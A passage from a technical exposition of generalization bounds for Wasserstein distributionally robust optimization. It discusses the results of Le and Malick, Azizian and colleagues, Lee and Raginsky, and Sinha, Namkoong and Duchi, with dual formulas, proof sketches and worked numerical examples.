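Sampling error thus slightly reduces the effective radius. The right-hand side is at least $R(P,f)$, which proves the certificate. It is also at least $R(Q,f)$ for every $Q$ with $W_1(P,Q)\le\rho-\alpha/\sqrt n$. Le and Malick state their main theorem only for $P$, but this step of the proof also covers shifted targets.

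The dual multiplier can fall to zero only if the ball is so large that a worst-case distribution puts all its mass where the loss is highest. For each $f$, this happens at a radius equal to the average distance from a source data point to the nearest maximiser of $f$. The smallest such radius over $F$ is the critical radius $\rho_{\text{crit}}$, and beyond it the robust risk of some function in $F$ no longer depends on the data. The proof requires $\rho_{\text{crit}}>0$, and the coverage guarantee for shifted targets holds for radii up to about a quarter of $\rho_{\text{crit}}$. A function with constant loss attains its maximum everywhere, so $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ is zero if $F$ contains one. This excludes the example with $f_0$ and Zeng and Lam's experiment. Le and Malick regard the restriction as harmless in practice, since a model with exactly the same loss on all data is unrealistic.

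Azizian and colleagues obtain a similar result for $W_2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust risk around the sample is at least $R(Q,f)$ for every $f$ in $F$ and every $Q$ with

$$W_2(P,Q)^2\le\rho(\rho-\rho_n),$$

where $\rho_n$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\rho_n=0.05$, the certificate covers all targets within 0.47 of the source, so sampling error uses up very little of the radius. Their assumptions are heavier: a compact and convex data space, twice differentiable losses, no loss with zero gradient on almost all source data, and either a growth condition near the maximisers or a further limit on the radius. They check the growth condition for linear and logistic regression.

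Le and Malick assume only a compact data space, continuous losses, $\rho_{\text{crit}}>0$ and a finite entropy integral $C(F)$, which measures the size of $F$ by how many functions it takes to approximate the class at each precision. Their radius limits the transport cost itself, which for $W_2$ is the squared distance, so their condition that it exceed $\alpha/\sqrt n$ requires a $W_2$ radius of order $n^{-1/4}$. This is larger than the $n^{-1/2}$ that Azizian and colleagues need under stronger assumptions. For $W_1$ the cost is the distance itself, so no conversion is needed.

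| result | distance | main restriction | order of smallest radius | error term | covers a target Q ≠ P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | W₁ | light tails, any F | n^(−1/max(2,d)) | none | if the radius also includes the shift |
| Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues | W₁ | linear models, weights away from zero | n^(−1/2) | none | no |
| Blanchet and coauthors | W₂ | fixed dimension, n → ∞ | n^(−1/2) | asymptotic only | no |
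| Gao | W₁ and W₂ | Lipschitz or smooth losses, Gaussian-type tails or stronger | n^(−1/2), up to logarithms | order 1/n, up to logarithms | no |
| Azizian and colleagues | W₂ | compact data, smooth losses | n^(−1/2) | none | yes |
| Le and Malick | general cost | compact data, finite C(F) | n^(−1/2) for W₁, n^(−1/4) for W₂ | none | yes, by a step in the proof |

These certificates also improve the excess-risk bound under shift. Zeng and Lam's three-term split needs $R(Q,\hat f)\le R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)$, and coverage is only one way to get it. Suppose the conditions of Le and Malick hold for $W_1$ and the radius is $\rho=W_1(P,Q)+\alpha/\sqrt n$, still well below $\rho_{\text{crit}}$. Their lower bound on the robust risk supplies the inequality. Their matching upper bound, $R_\rho(P_n,f)\le R_{\rho+\alpha/\sqrt n}(P,f)$, controls the term for $f_Q^*$. Together they give

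$$R(Q,\hat f)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\le 2L_Q^*\Big(W_1(P,Q)+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. This is Zeng and Lam's bound with $n^{-1/2}$ in place of $n^{-1/d}$, but the rest of the class has come back in through $\alpha$:

$$\alpha=48\Big(M+\frac1{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\Big)\Big(C(F)+\frac2{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\Big)+\frac{2M}{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\delta},$$

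where $M$ is the largest absolute loss in the class. For a model with $k$ parameters, $C(F)$ grows like $\sqrt k$, so a network with millions of weights has a large $\alpha$ even if its inputs have few dimensions. Outside linear models, Le and Malick prove that $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ exists but give no value for it, so a user cannot compute the radius from their theorem. The constants are also large. If $M$, $C(F)$, $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ and $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ all equal 1 and $\delta=0.05$, then $\alpha$ is about 293, and the theorem applies only from about 2.6 million examples. At that sample size, the smallest radius it allows is 0.18.

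## The excess-risk theorem for Wasserstein balls

Lee and Raginsky bound the excess robust risk, which is the gap between the trained model's worst-case risk around $P$ and the lowest achievable worst-case risk. Their bound holds for any radius the user chooses and shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. The exact certificates do not bound this gap by themselves.

### The statement

Their Theorem 2 has three assumptions:

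- The data space is bounded. Its diameter, written diam, is the largest distance between two points in it.
- Every loss lies between 0 and $M$.
- Every function in $F$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$.

The size of $F$ enters through the entropy integral. Let $N(F,u)$ be the smallest number of functions such that every $f\in F$ is within $u$ of one of them at every point of the data space. Then

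$$C(F)=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log N(F,u)}\,du.$$

Now let $\hat f$ minimise the robust risk $R_\rho(P_n,f)$ over a $W_p$ ball of radius $\rho>0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_\rho(P,f)\ \le\ \frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,L\,\mathrm{diam}^p}{\sqrt n\,\rho^{p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Both robust risks on the left are worst cases around the source, not the sample. They use the same radius, which need not shrink as $n$ grows. A user who sets $\rho=0.1$ as a guess about future shift can keep it there, and the right-hand side still goes to zero. Lee and Raginsky point out that most earlier work on DRO instead minimised a worst case around the sample but judged the result by its risk on $P$.

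For a target $Q$ within $\rho$ of $P$, the theorem implies that $R(Q,\hat f)$ is at most the lowest achievable robust risk plus the error term on the right-hand side. Comparing $\hat f$ with the best function for $Q$ requires a further step, which Lee and Raginsky use for domain adaptation.

### Duality: one multiplier instead of all distributions

The proof rests on the dual formula behind the exact certificates, here for general $p$ and with the source as the centre:

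$$R_\rho(P,f)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_{\lambda,f}(Z)]\Big\},\qquad \phi_{\lambda,f}(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{f(z')-\lambda\|z-z'\|^p\big\}.$$

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a proof that needs only convex duality for functions of one variable.

Let $V(r)$ be the highest risk over all distributions whose transport cost from $P$ is at most $r$, so that $R_\rho(P,f)=V(\rho^p)$. The function $V$ is concave because if $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ have transport costs $r_1$ and $r_2$, their equal mixture has transport cost at most $(r_1+r_2)/2$, and its risk is the average of theirs.

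A concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie above it. Among lines with slope $\lambda$, the lowest that stays above $V$ is $\lambda r+\sup_s\{V(s)-\lambda s\}$. Hence, for $r>0$,

$$V(r)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\sup_{s\ge0}\{V(s)-\lambda s\}\Big\}.$$

The inner supremum is the highest value an adversary can achieve when transport is unlimited but carries a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. Because the points share no transport budget, the adversary can move each $z$ separately to wherever $f(z')-\lambda\|z-z'\|^p$ is highest. The average of these maxima is $\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_{\lambda,f}(Z)]$.

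Optimising each point separately requires a measurability condition, and Zhang and colleagues show that the formula fails without it. The formula can also fail at $\rho=0$, because $V$ may jump there while the right-hand side is continuous.

The earlier two-function example makes a good test, this time with a jump of 10 instead of 100 in the loss of the fragile function $f_1$ at the edge of the uniform source. For $p=1$ and a point $z<1$, the adversary either leaves the point alone or moves it to the edge, so $\phi_{\lambda,f_1}(z)=\max\{0,\,10-\lambda(1-z)\}$. For $\lambda\ge10$ the mean of this over the source is $50/\lambda$. At $\rho=0.02$ the formula becomes

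$$R_\rho(P,f_1)=\min_\lambda\Big\{0.02\,\lambda+\frac{50}{\lambda}\Big\}=2,$$

with the minimum at $\lambda=50$. At that price, it pays to move every point within $10/50=0.2$ of the edge. Moving that fifth of the mass costs $0.2\times0.1=0.02$, which is exactly the radius, and it gives a risk of $0.2\times10=2$. The multiplier is also the marginal price of robustness, since a slightly larger radius would raise the worst-case risk by 50 per unit of radius.

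Duality results of this kind developed over about a decade. Kuhn and colleagues trace the study of transport balls to Georg Pflug and David Wozabal, who used them in 2007 for portfolio choice over a finite set of outcomes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn later proved duality for balls around an empirical distribution in a convex data space. Lee and Raginsky need the formula around $P$ as well as $P_n$, so they use a more general result from Gao and Kleywegt's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), which allows any centre, any complete separable metric space and any upper semicontinuous loss.

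Gao and Kleywegt's proof also shows that if a worst-case distribution around a sample exists, there is one with at most $n+1$ points. Each training example moves as a whole to a new place, except that at most one splits in two. Suppose ten examples come from the source above and the largest is 0.75. With $\rho=0.02$, the adversary can move a mass of $0.02/0.25=0.08$ from 0.75 to 1. The example at 0.75 has mass 0.1, so four fifths of it moves and one fifth stays, and the robust risk of $f_1$ around this sample is 0.8.

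### The Lipschitz condition keeps the multiplier in an interval

The formula minimises over all $\lambda\ge 0$. Uniform convergence over this unbounded range would be awkward to prove, but the Lipschitz condition makes it unnecessary. When $p=1$ and $\lambda\ge L$, moving a point increases the loss by no more than the transport penalty, so $\phi_{\lambda,f}=f$. Raising $\lambda$ above $L$ then only increases $\lambda\rho$, so the minimum must lie at some $\lambda\le L$.

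For general $p$, let $\tilde\lambda$ attain the minimum. Since $\phi_{\lambda,f}\ge f$,

$$\tilde\lambda\rho^p\ \le\ \tilde\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_{\tilde\lambda,f}]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\ =\ R_\rho(P,f)-R(P,f)\ \le\ L\rho.$$

The last inequality holds because distributions within $\rho$ in $W_p$ are also within $\rho$ in $W_1$. Dividing by $\rho^p$ gives $\tilde\lambda\le L\rho^{-(p-1)}$. The same argument applies to any centre, including $P_n$. With $L=1$ and $\rho=0.02$, the interval $[0,L\rho^{-(p-1)}]$ is $[0,1]$ for $p=1$ and $[0,50]$ for $p=2$.

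### Uniform convergence over pairs

Let $f_\rho$ be the function in $F$ with the lowest robust risk around $P$. Because $\hat f$ minimises the robust risk around $P_n$,

$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P,f_\rho)\le\big(R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\big)+\big(R_\rho(P_n,f_\rho)-R_\rho(P,f_\rho)\big).$$

Let $\hat\lambda$ be the multiplier that attains the minimum for $\hat f$ around the sample. It may not be optimal around $P$, but any multiplier gives an upper bound there. Using $\hat\lambda$ in both places yields

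$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_{\hat\lambda,\hat f}]-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_{\hat\lambda,\hat f}],$$

because the terms $\hat\lambda\rho^p$ cancel. A difference between two worst cases has become a difference between the true mean and the sample mean of one function.

The same argument works for $f_\rho$ and the multiplier that is optimal around $P$. Neither depends on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded variables, limits their contribution to $M\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.

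The pair $(\hat\lambda,\hat f)$ does depend on the data, so Lee and Raginsky bound the gap for all pairs at once, with $f\in F$ and $\lambda$ in the interval. Every $\phi_{\lambda,f}$ has values between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the largest gap over all pairs is then at most

$$2\,\mathfrak R_n+M\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the Rademacher average $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how closely functions in the class can match random signs attached to the examples. To bound it, they count how many functions $\phi_{\lambda,f}$ differ noticeably from one another. Two of them are close whenever their ingredients are close:

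$$|\phi_{\lambda,f}(z)-\phi_{\lambda',f'}(z)|\ \le\ \sup_{z'}|f(z')-f'(z')|+\mathrm{diam}^p\,|\lambda-\lambda'|.$$

To approximate every pair within $u$, it is enough to approximate $F$ within $u/2$ and the interval within $u/(2\,\mathrm{diam}^p)$. A theorem by Richard Dudley turns such counts into a bound on the Rademacher average, here

$$\mathfrak R_n\le\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{24\,L\,\mathrm{diam}^p}{\sqrt n\,\rho^{p-1}}.$$

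Doubling this and adding the two deviation terms, $2M\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ and $M\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, gives the theorem. Searching over all distributions in the ball loosens the bound about as much as adding one parameter to the model would.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) also controls the sampling error of the dual function uniformly over $\lambda$, for a learner that updates its decision as data arrive.

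### Where the dimension went

This proof does not use the distance $W_1(P,P_n)$, which converges slowly in high dimension. Coverage requires the sample mean to be close to the true mean for every 1-Lipschitz function, but the proof of Theorem 2 needs this only for the functions $\phi_{\lambda,f}$. The ball around $P_n$ need not contain $P$, and the worst distribution around $P_n$ may be very different from the worst one around $P$, as long as their risks are close.

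Coverage gives another bound. For $p=1$ every $\phi_{\lambda,f}$ in the class has Lipschitz constant at most $L$, so the excess robust risk is at most $2L\,W_1(P,P_n)$ whatever the size of $F$. This bound has the slow rate but no large constants, so it is closer to Theorem 2 than the rates suggest. Take data that are uniform on a ten-dimensional cube of diameter 1, and a class with $L=M=1$ and $C(F)=4.74$. By the volume argument used earlier for the unit cube, $2W_1(P,P_n)$ is at least 0.067 with a million examples and at least 0.027 with ten billion. At $\delta=0.05$, Theorem 2 gives 0.28 with a million examples and 0.0028 with ten billion. Coverage could therefore give the better bound with a million examples, but with ten billion its bound is at least nine times as large.

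The dimension can also return through $C(F)$, since models for high-dimensional data usually have many parameters.

### The bound in numbers

The value $C(F)=4.74$ belongs to a small model. Suppose $F$ has ten parameters that range over a unit ball, and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the parameters. Then $N(F,u)\le(3/u)^{10}$ for $u<1$, and the entropy integral is at most $1.5\sqrt{10}\approx4.74$. With diameter, $L$ and $M$ equal to 1, $p=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem gives

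$$\frac{48\times4.74+48+3\sqrt{\log(40)/2}}{\sqrt n}=\frac{227.5+48+4.1}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{280}{\sqrt n}.$$

| examples n | bound on excess robust risk |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 |
| 78,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.088 |

No loss exceeds 1, so the excess robust risk cannot exceed 1, and the bound is uninformative until $n$ passes roughly 78,000, which is a lot of data for ten parameters. About four fifths of the total comes from the entropy integral, which would also appear in an ordinary ERM bound, with a smaller constant.

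Lee and Raginsky also note that if the ERM solution is $L$-Lipschitz, its excess robust risk is at most its ordinary excess risk plus $L\rho$. In the numerical example, the same entropy argument applied directly to $F$ bounds the ordinary excess risk by about $118/\sqrt n$. The bounds on excess robust risk are therefore $280/\sqrt n$ for DRO and $118/\sqrt n+\rho$ for ERM. The DRO bound is smaller only above about 650,000 examples at $\rho=0.2$, and above about 65 million at $\rho=0.02$. Since both are upper bounds, this does not show that ERM is better below those sizes, but the theorem gives little reason to prefer DRO for smooth losses and small radii.

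For $p=1$ the bound does not depend on the radius. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) objects that the theorem does not reduce to the usual ERM bound at $\rho=0$, where DRO is simply ERM. The rate is right, but the term $48L\,\mathrm{diam}/\sqrt n$ remains even though there is no worst case to search for at radius zero. An earlier version of Lee and Raginsky's bound went to infinity as the radius shrank to zero, and the present bound still does for $p>1$.

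### A fragile function that robust training sometimes picks

The two-function class shows what can go wrong on a small sample. It contains $f_1$ and the constant function $f_0$, which has loss 1 everywhere. At $\rho=0.02$ the robust risk of $f_1$ around $P$ is 2, as computed above, so $f_0$ is the right choice and picking $f_1$ gives an excess robust risk of 1.

DRO uses only the sample, which here has ten examples. It picks the fragile function $f_1$ if the adversary cannot raise the average loss of $f_1$ on the sample to 1. Since the loss at the edge is 10, the adversary needs a mass of 0.1 there, which is one training example. Moving the largest example to the edge uses 0.1 times its distance from the edge, and the budget is 0.02, so the adversary can do this only if the distance is at most 0.2. DRO therefore picks $f_1$ whenever all ten examples fall below 0.8, which happens with probability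 $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, while ERM always picks it.

| radius ρ | robust risk of f₁ around P | excess robust risk if DRO picks f₁ | probability that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 35% |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 4.47 | 3.47 | 0 |

A larger radius makes the mistake worse but much rarer. Lee and Raginsky describe the radius as an "exploratory budget" that lets the learner test functions at points it has never seen. If the radius is too small, the test does not reach the place where $f_1$ fails.

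The example also shows why the theorem uses the complexity of $F$ over the whole data space. On the source, $f_1$ has loss 0 whether it jumps to 10 or to 1,000 at the edge, so any complexity measure computed from source data, including the Rademacher average of $F$, is the same in both cases. If we raise the jump to 1,000 and cut the radius to 0.0002, DRO still picks $f_1$ with probability $0.8^{10}$, but the excess robust risk of that choice is 19 instead of 1. The entropy integral does change, because it compares functions at every point where the target might put mass.

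Theorem 2 does not cover this class because a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. Lee and Raginsky prove a variant that needs only one smooth function in the class.

### A bound that reads the multiplier off the data

Their Theorem 1 drops the Lipschitz condition altogether and assumes only a bounded data space and bounded, upper semicontinuous losses. It is a certificate for the robust risk around the source. For any $t>0$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-2t^2}$, every $f\in F$ satisfies

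$$R_\rho(P,f)\le\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{(\lambda+1)\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_{\lambda,f}]+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(\lambda+1)}{n}}\Big\}+\frac{24\,C(F)+Mt}{\sqrt n}.$$

Apart from the corrections, the expression in braces is the dual formula for the robust risk around the sample. Everything in it is computable given $C(F)$ and $M$, so the bound adapts to the trained function. The minimum lies at a small $\lambda$ if that function is smooth near the data and at a large $\lambda$ if it is steep. The sampling error grows only with $\sqrt{\log(\lambda+1)}$, which is 2.0 at $\lambda=50$ and 2.9 at $\lambda=5{,}000$.

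The proof starts with a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, for which the entropy argument gives the bound without the logarithm. Lee and Raginsky then apply this bound to $\lambda=1,2,3,\dots$ with slightly more confidence at each step, so that the failure probabilities add up to at most $2e^{-2t^2}$. They round a multiplier between two integers up to the next one. Rounding up can only lower $\phi_{\lambda,f}$ and adds at most 1 to $\lambda$, which is why the formula has $\lambda+1$ in front of $\rho^p$.

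That rounding leaves an error of $\rho^p$ that does not vanish as $n$ grows. It's harmless for the fragile function above, where it adds 0.02 to a robust risk of 2. For a smooth class, it can be as large as the effect of the shift. With $L=1$, $p=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, shift can raise the risk by at most 0.1, and the rounding error is also 0.1. The choice of whole numbers is arbitrary, however. A grid with steps of $1/\sqrt n$ would shrink the error to $\rho^p/\sqrt n$, with only a small increase in the logarithmic term, from $\log(\lambda+1)$ to $\log(\lambda\sqrt n+1)$.

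Le and Malick count Lee and Raginsky's results among the first "approximate" bounds for Wasserstein DRO, because the robust risk on the sample bounds the target quantity only up to error terms. However, Theorem 1 does not require a minimum radius or a positive critical radius, as Le and Malick's exact certificate does.

### Fixing the multiplier in advance

At about the same time, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a training method for neural networks on the same dual function. The user chooses $\lambda$ instead of a radius, and training minimises the average of $\phi_{\lambda,f}$ over the examples. In practice, training perturbs each example to raise its loss, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, then updates the model on the perturbed examples.

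The penalty makes the worst perturbation easier to compute. Finding it within a fixed box is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But if the loss is smooth in the data and $\lambda$ is large enough, the function $f(z')-\lambda\|z-z'\|^2$ is concave in $z'$ with a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. A large $\lambda$ keeps the perturbations small, so the guarantee covers only modest shifts. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

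The certificate follows from the fact that any multiplier gives an upper bound. For a fixed $\lambda$, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, all $f\in F$ and all radii $\rho\ge0$ satisfy

$$R_\rho(P,f)\le\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_{\lambda,f}]+\epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and contains an entropy integral. Sinha and colleagues state the theorem for all $\lambda$ at once, but their proof treats $\lambda$ as fixed. Lee and Raginsky's grid of multipliers, with its extra logarithm, supplies the missing step.

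A single $\lambda$ cannot be optimal for every radius. The certificate is tight at the radius that the perturbations actually reach on the training data, defined by

$$\hat\rho^{\,p}=\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\big[\|T(Z)-Z\|^p\big],$$

where $T(z)$ is the worst perturbation of $z$. At this radius, the right-hand side without $\epsilon_n$ equals the exact robust risk around the sample. For example, take the loss $z^2$ on a long interval around zero, a sample in which $z^2$ averages 1, $p=2$ and $\lambda=3$. The worst perturbation moves each $z$ to $1.5z$, which gives $\hat\rho=0.5$ and $\phi_{\lambda,f}(z)=1.5z^2$.

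| radius ρ | robust risk around the sample, (1 + ρ)² | certificate with λ = 3, without ε_n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.50 |

Training determines the radius $\hat\rho$, which can differ between two models trained with the same $\lambda$. A user who wants protection at a particular radius must therefore search for the right $\lambda$. Lee and Raginsky suggest approximating DRO at radius $\rho$ by running the method on a fine grid of $\lambda$ values over the interval $[0,L\rho^{-(p-1)}]$.

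Sinha and colleagues plotted their certificate against the worst-case test loss for a small network on synthetic data and a classifier of handwritten digits. The certificate held at all the radii shown, and on the synthetic data it was almost tight near $\hat\rho$. However, they left $\epsilon_n$ out of the plots, so the plotted curve is lower than the bound that the theorem guarantees. Because the certificate held without this term, the plots are good evidence that the sampling error was small in these two cases. They acknowledge that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

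Their alternative is to apply duality directly to a set of test examples. The inequality $R_\rho(P_{\text{test}},f)\le\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}[\phi_{\lambda,f}]$, where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the empirical distribution of those examples, does not require $\epsilon_n$ and holds with certainty. But it only covers distributions within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of $P_{\text{test}}$, and in high dimension the distribution that generated the examples may be farther away.

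The most common upper bound on the robust risk around a sample is $R(P_n,f)+L\rho$, which is often conservative and is useless without a finite $L$. For losses that are not smooth, *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces $L\rho$ with a quantity that depends on how the loss grows around the training examples. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest increase in loss from moving any one example by at most $t$. For $p=1$, the robust risk exceeds the training loss by at most $g(\rho)$, where $g$ is the smallest concave function above $\Delta$.

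The fragile function $f_1$ shows the gain. With the largest example at 0.75, $\Delta(t)$ is 0 for $t<0.25$ and 10 from there on, and the smallest concave function above it rises as $40t$ until it reaches 10. At $\rho=0.02$ this concave function equals 0.8, which is exactly the robust risk found earlier for this sample, even though $f_1$ has no Lipschitz constant. To get from the sample to the source, however, Chu returns to using a ball large enough to contain $P$, with a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$.

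## What the theorem requires of the function class and the radius

Each assumption of Theorem 2 supports a particular step of the proof. A weaker condition can replace the Lipschitz condition, which looks like the most restrictive assumption. The size of the function class usually determines whether the bound is informative.

### Bounded losses and bounded data

The proof uses the loss bound $M$ in Hoeffding's inequality and its extension to suprema. Without such a bound, a rare and very large loss can dominate the risk without appearing in the sample. For example, a function with loss 1,000,000 on an event of probability 1 in 100,000, and loss 0 otherwise, has risk 10. About 90% of samples of size 10,000 do not contain the event, so the function's average loss on them is 0. On those samples, DRO selects this function over one with a constant loss of 5, unless the ball contains distributions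 under which the event can occur. Setting $M=1{,}000{,}000$ makes the last term of Theorem 2 about 41,000, so the theorem still holds but is uninformative.

Lee and Raginsky use the diameter when they count multipliers, because it limits how fast $\phi_{\lambda,f}$ changes with $\lambda$. On an unbounded space there may be no such limit. For the loss $|z|$ on the real line and $p=1$, the function $\phi_\lambda$ equals $|z|$ at $\lambda=1$ but is infinite at $\lambda=0.99$, because each unit of distance adds 1 to the loss and only 0.99 to the penalty. Unbounded data therefore require a different proof, which is sometimes easier. By a lemma in Gao, a loss such as $|z|$ that attains its steepest slope $L$ infinitely far from the data has robust risk exactly $R(P,f)+L\rho$ for every centre $P$, so its robust risk has the same sampling error as its ordinary risk.

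### Why the size of the class depends on points outside the source

The fragile function showed that a measure of class size computed only on the source is enough for ERM but can be inadequate for DRO. A second example shows which step of the proof would fail with such a measure. Let $P$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, inside the data space $[0,2]$, and let $F$ contain $g_0(z)=0$ and $g_1(z)=10\max\{0,z-1\}$. Both functions are zero on the source, so the Rademacher average of $F$ is zero on every sample from $P$. This is correct for ERM, because neither function's average loss has any sampling error.

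The dual functions do differ on the source. Take $p=1$ and $\lambda=5$. The adversary gains by moving every point to 2, where $g_1$ has loss 10, so $\phi_{5,g_1}(z)=10-5(2-z)=5z$ on $[0,1]$, while $\phi_{5,g_0}$ is zero. The mean of $5z$ is 2.5, and its sample mean has a standard deviation of $1.44/\sqrt n$. The entropy integral accounts for this sampling error because $g_0$ and $g_1$ differ by 10 at the point 2, whereas no measure computed from losses on the source reflects it. The integral equals $5\sqrt{\log 2}\approx4.2$.

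For the fragile function with $p=1$, Lee and Raginsky let the jump grow in proportion to $1/\rho$, and the excess robust risk of the wrong choice grows like $\rho^{-1/2}$ as $\rho$ shrinks.

### The Lipschitz condition for two common losses

The hinge loss is $\max\{0,1-y\,h(x)\}$, where $y$ is 1 or −1 and $h$ is the predictor. It changes by at most 1 per unit of change in $y\,h(x)$. Moving $x$ changes $h(x)$ by at most $L_h$ times the distance moved, where $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$, and flipping the label changes $y\,h(x)$ by $2|h(x)|$. Lee and Raginsky add 1 to the distance for a flipped label, so the Lipschitz constant of the loss is at most $\max\{2\sup|h|,\,L_h\}$.

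If $h$ has slope 1 and values between −3 and 3, the constant is 6, entirely because of the label term. Le and Malick leave the distance assigned to a label flip, $\kappa$, as a free parameter. The label term is $2\sup|h|/\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ reduces it but increases the diameter of the data space. For $p=1$, only the product of the two matters. Suppose the inputs lie in a region of diameter 1.

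| price of a flipped label | Lipschitz constant | diameter | product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an infinite penalty for changing labels, no mass changes its label, so only distances between inputs with the same label count. Raising the penalty also shrinks the ball. At $\rho=0.1$, the adversary can flip 1/10 of the labels if the penalty is 1, but only 1/60 if it is 6. The smaller product therefore comes with less protection against label changes.

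The squared loss $(y-h(x))^2$ has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded space, because its slope grows with the error. If $|y|\le B$, the error is at most $B+\sup|h|$, and the constant is at most $2(B+\sup|h|)\sqrt{1+L_h^2}$.

For $p=2$, Lee and Raginsky also prove an inequality that uses an average slope instead of the steepest one. If the gradient of $h$ at $x$ is at most $a\|x\|$, the robust risk exceeds the risk on any distribution in the ball by at most

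$$4\rho\,(B+\sup|h|)(1+a\,\sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest root mean square of $\|X\|$ over the ball. (They print the mean of $\|X\|$, but their proof gives the root mean square.) By the triangle inequality, $\sigma$ is at most its value under $P$ plus $\rho$. A predictor can therefore be steep far from the origin without much harm if little mass can get there. The inequality compares a robust risk with a risk on one distribution, and Theorem 2 itself still needs a common $L$.

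### One well-behaved function is enough

Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 3 keeps the bounds on data and losses but drops the common Lipschitz constant. It requires only one function $f_0$ in $F$ that satisfies

$$f_0(z)\le C_0\|z-z_0\|^p$$

for some point $z_0$ and constant $C_0$. For squared loss and $p=2$, the predictor that always answers 0 qualifies with $C_0=1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

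$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_\rho(P,f)\le\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{24\,C_0(2\,\mathrm{diam})^p}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\mathrm{diam}}{\rho}\Big)^p\Big)+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof needs an upper limit on the multiplier $\hat\lambda$ of the trained function, and a comparison with $f_0$ supplies it. Losses are non-negative, so the dual formula gives $\hat\lambda\rho^p\le R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)$. DRO chose $\hat f$ over $f_0$, so $R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\le R_\rho(P_n,f_0)$. Hence

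$$\hat\lambda\le\frac{R_\rho(P_n,f_0)}{\rho^p}.$$

A function that rises steeply near the data has a large multiplier and therefore a high robust risk, so DRO rejects it in favour of $f_0$. As $\rho$ grows, DRO also rejects functions with lower multipliers, which leaves fewer pairs $(\lambda,f)$ to cover and improves the bound.

The stated condition implies $f_0(z_0)=0$, so the constant function $f_0=1$ from the fragile example does not meet it. The argument still works because it uses only the robust risk of $f_0$, which is 1. At $\rho=0.02$ and $p=1$, the multiplier is at most 50, and it was 40 for the earlier sample whose largest point was 0.75.

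No smooth function is necessary. In any class of bounded losses, no robust risk exceeds $M$, so $\hat\lambda\le M/\rho^p$ and the middle term becomes $48M(\mathrm{diam}/\rho)^p/\sqrt n$. A good $f_0$ only makes the constant smaller. The table compares the middle terms, omitting the factor $1/\sqrt n$, for $p=2$ and diameter 1 in a class with large losses.

| radius ρ | Theorem 2, L = 100 | Theorem 3, C₀ = 1 | loss bound alone, M = 100 |
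|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48,000 | 9,696 | 480,000 |
| 0.5 | 9,600 | 480 | 19,200 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 192 | 4,800 |

A smaller bound at a larger radius does not imply a better model. Lee and Raginsky point out that the robust risk can then lie further above the ordinary risk, so DRO comes closer to minimising an objective that may be less useful.

### What happens at small radii

As $\rho$ goes to zero, DRO reduces to ERM, but the middle term of Theorem 2 stays the same for $p=1$ and goes to infinity for $p>1$. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lee and Raginsky objected to this divergence in 2018, arguing that a weaker adversary should make the problem easier.

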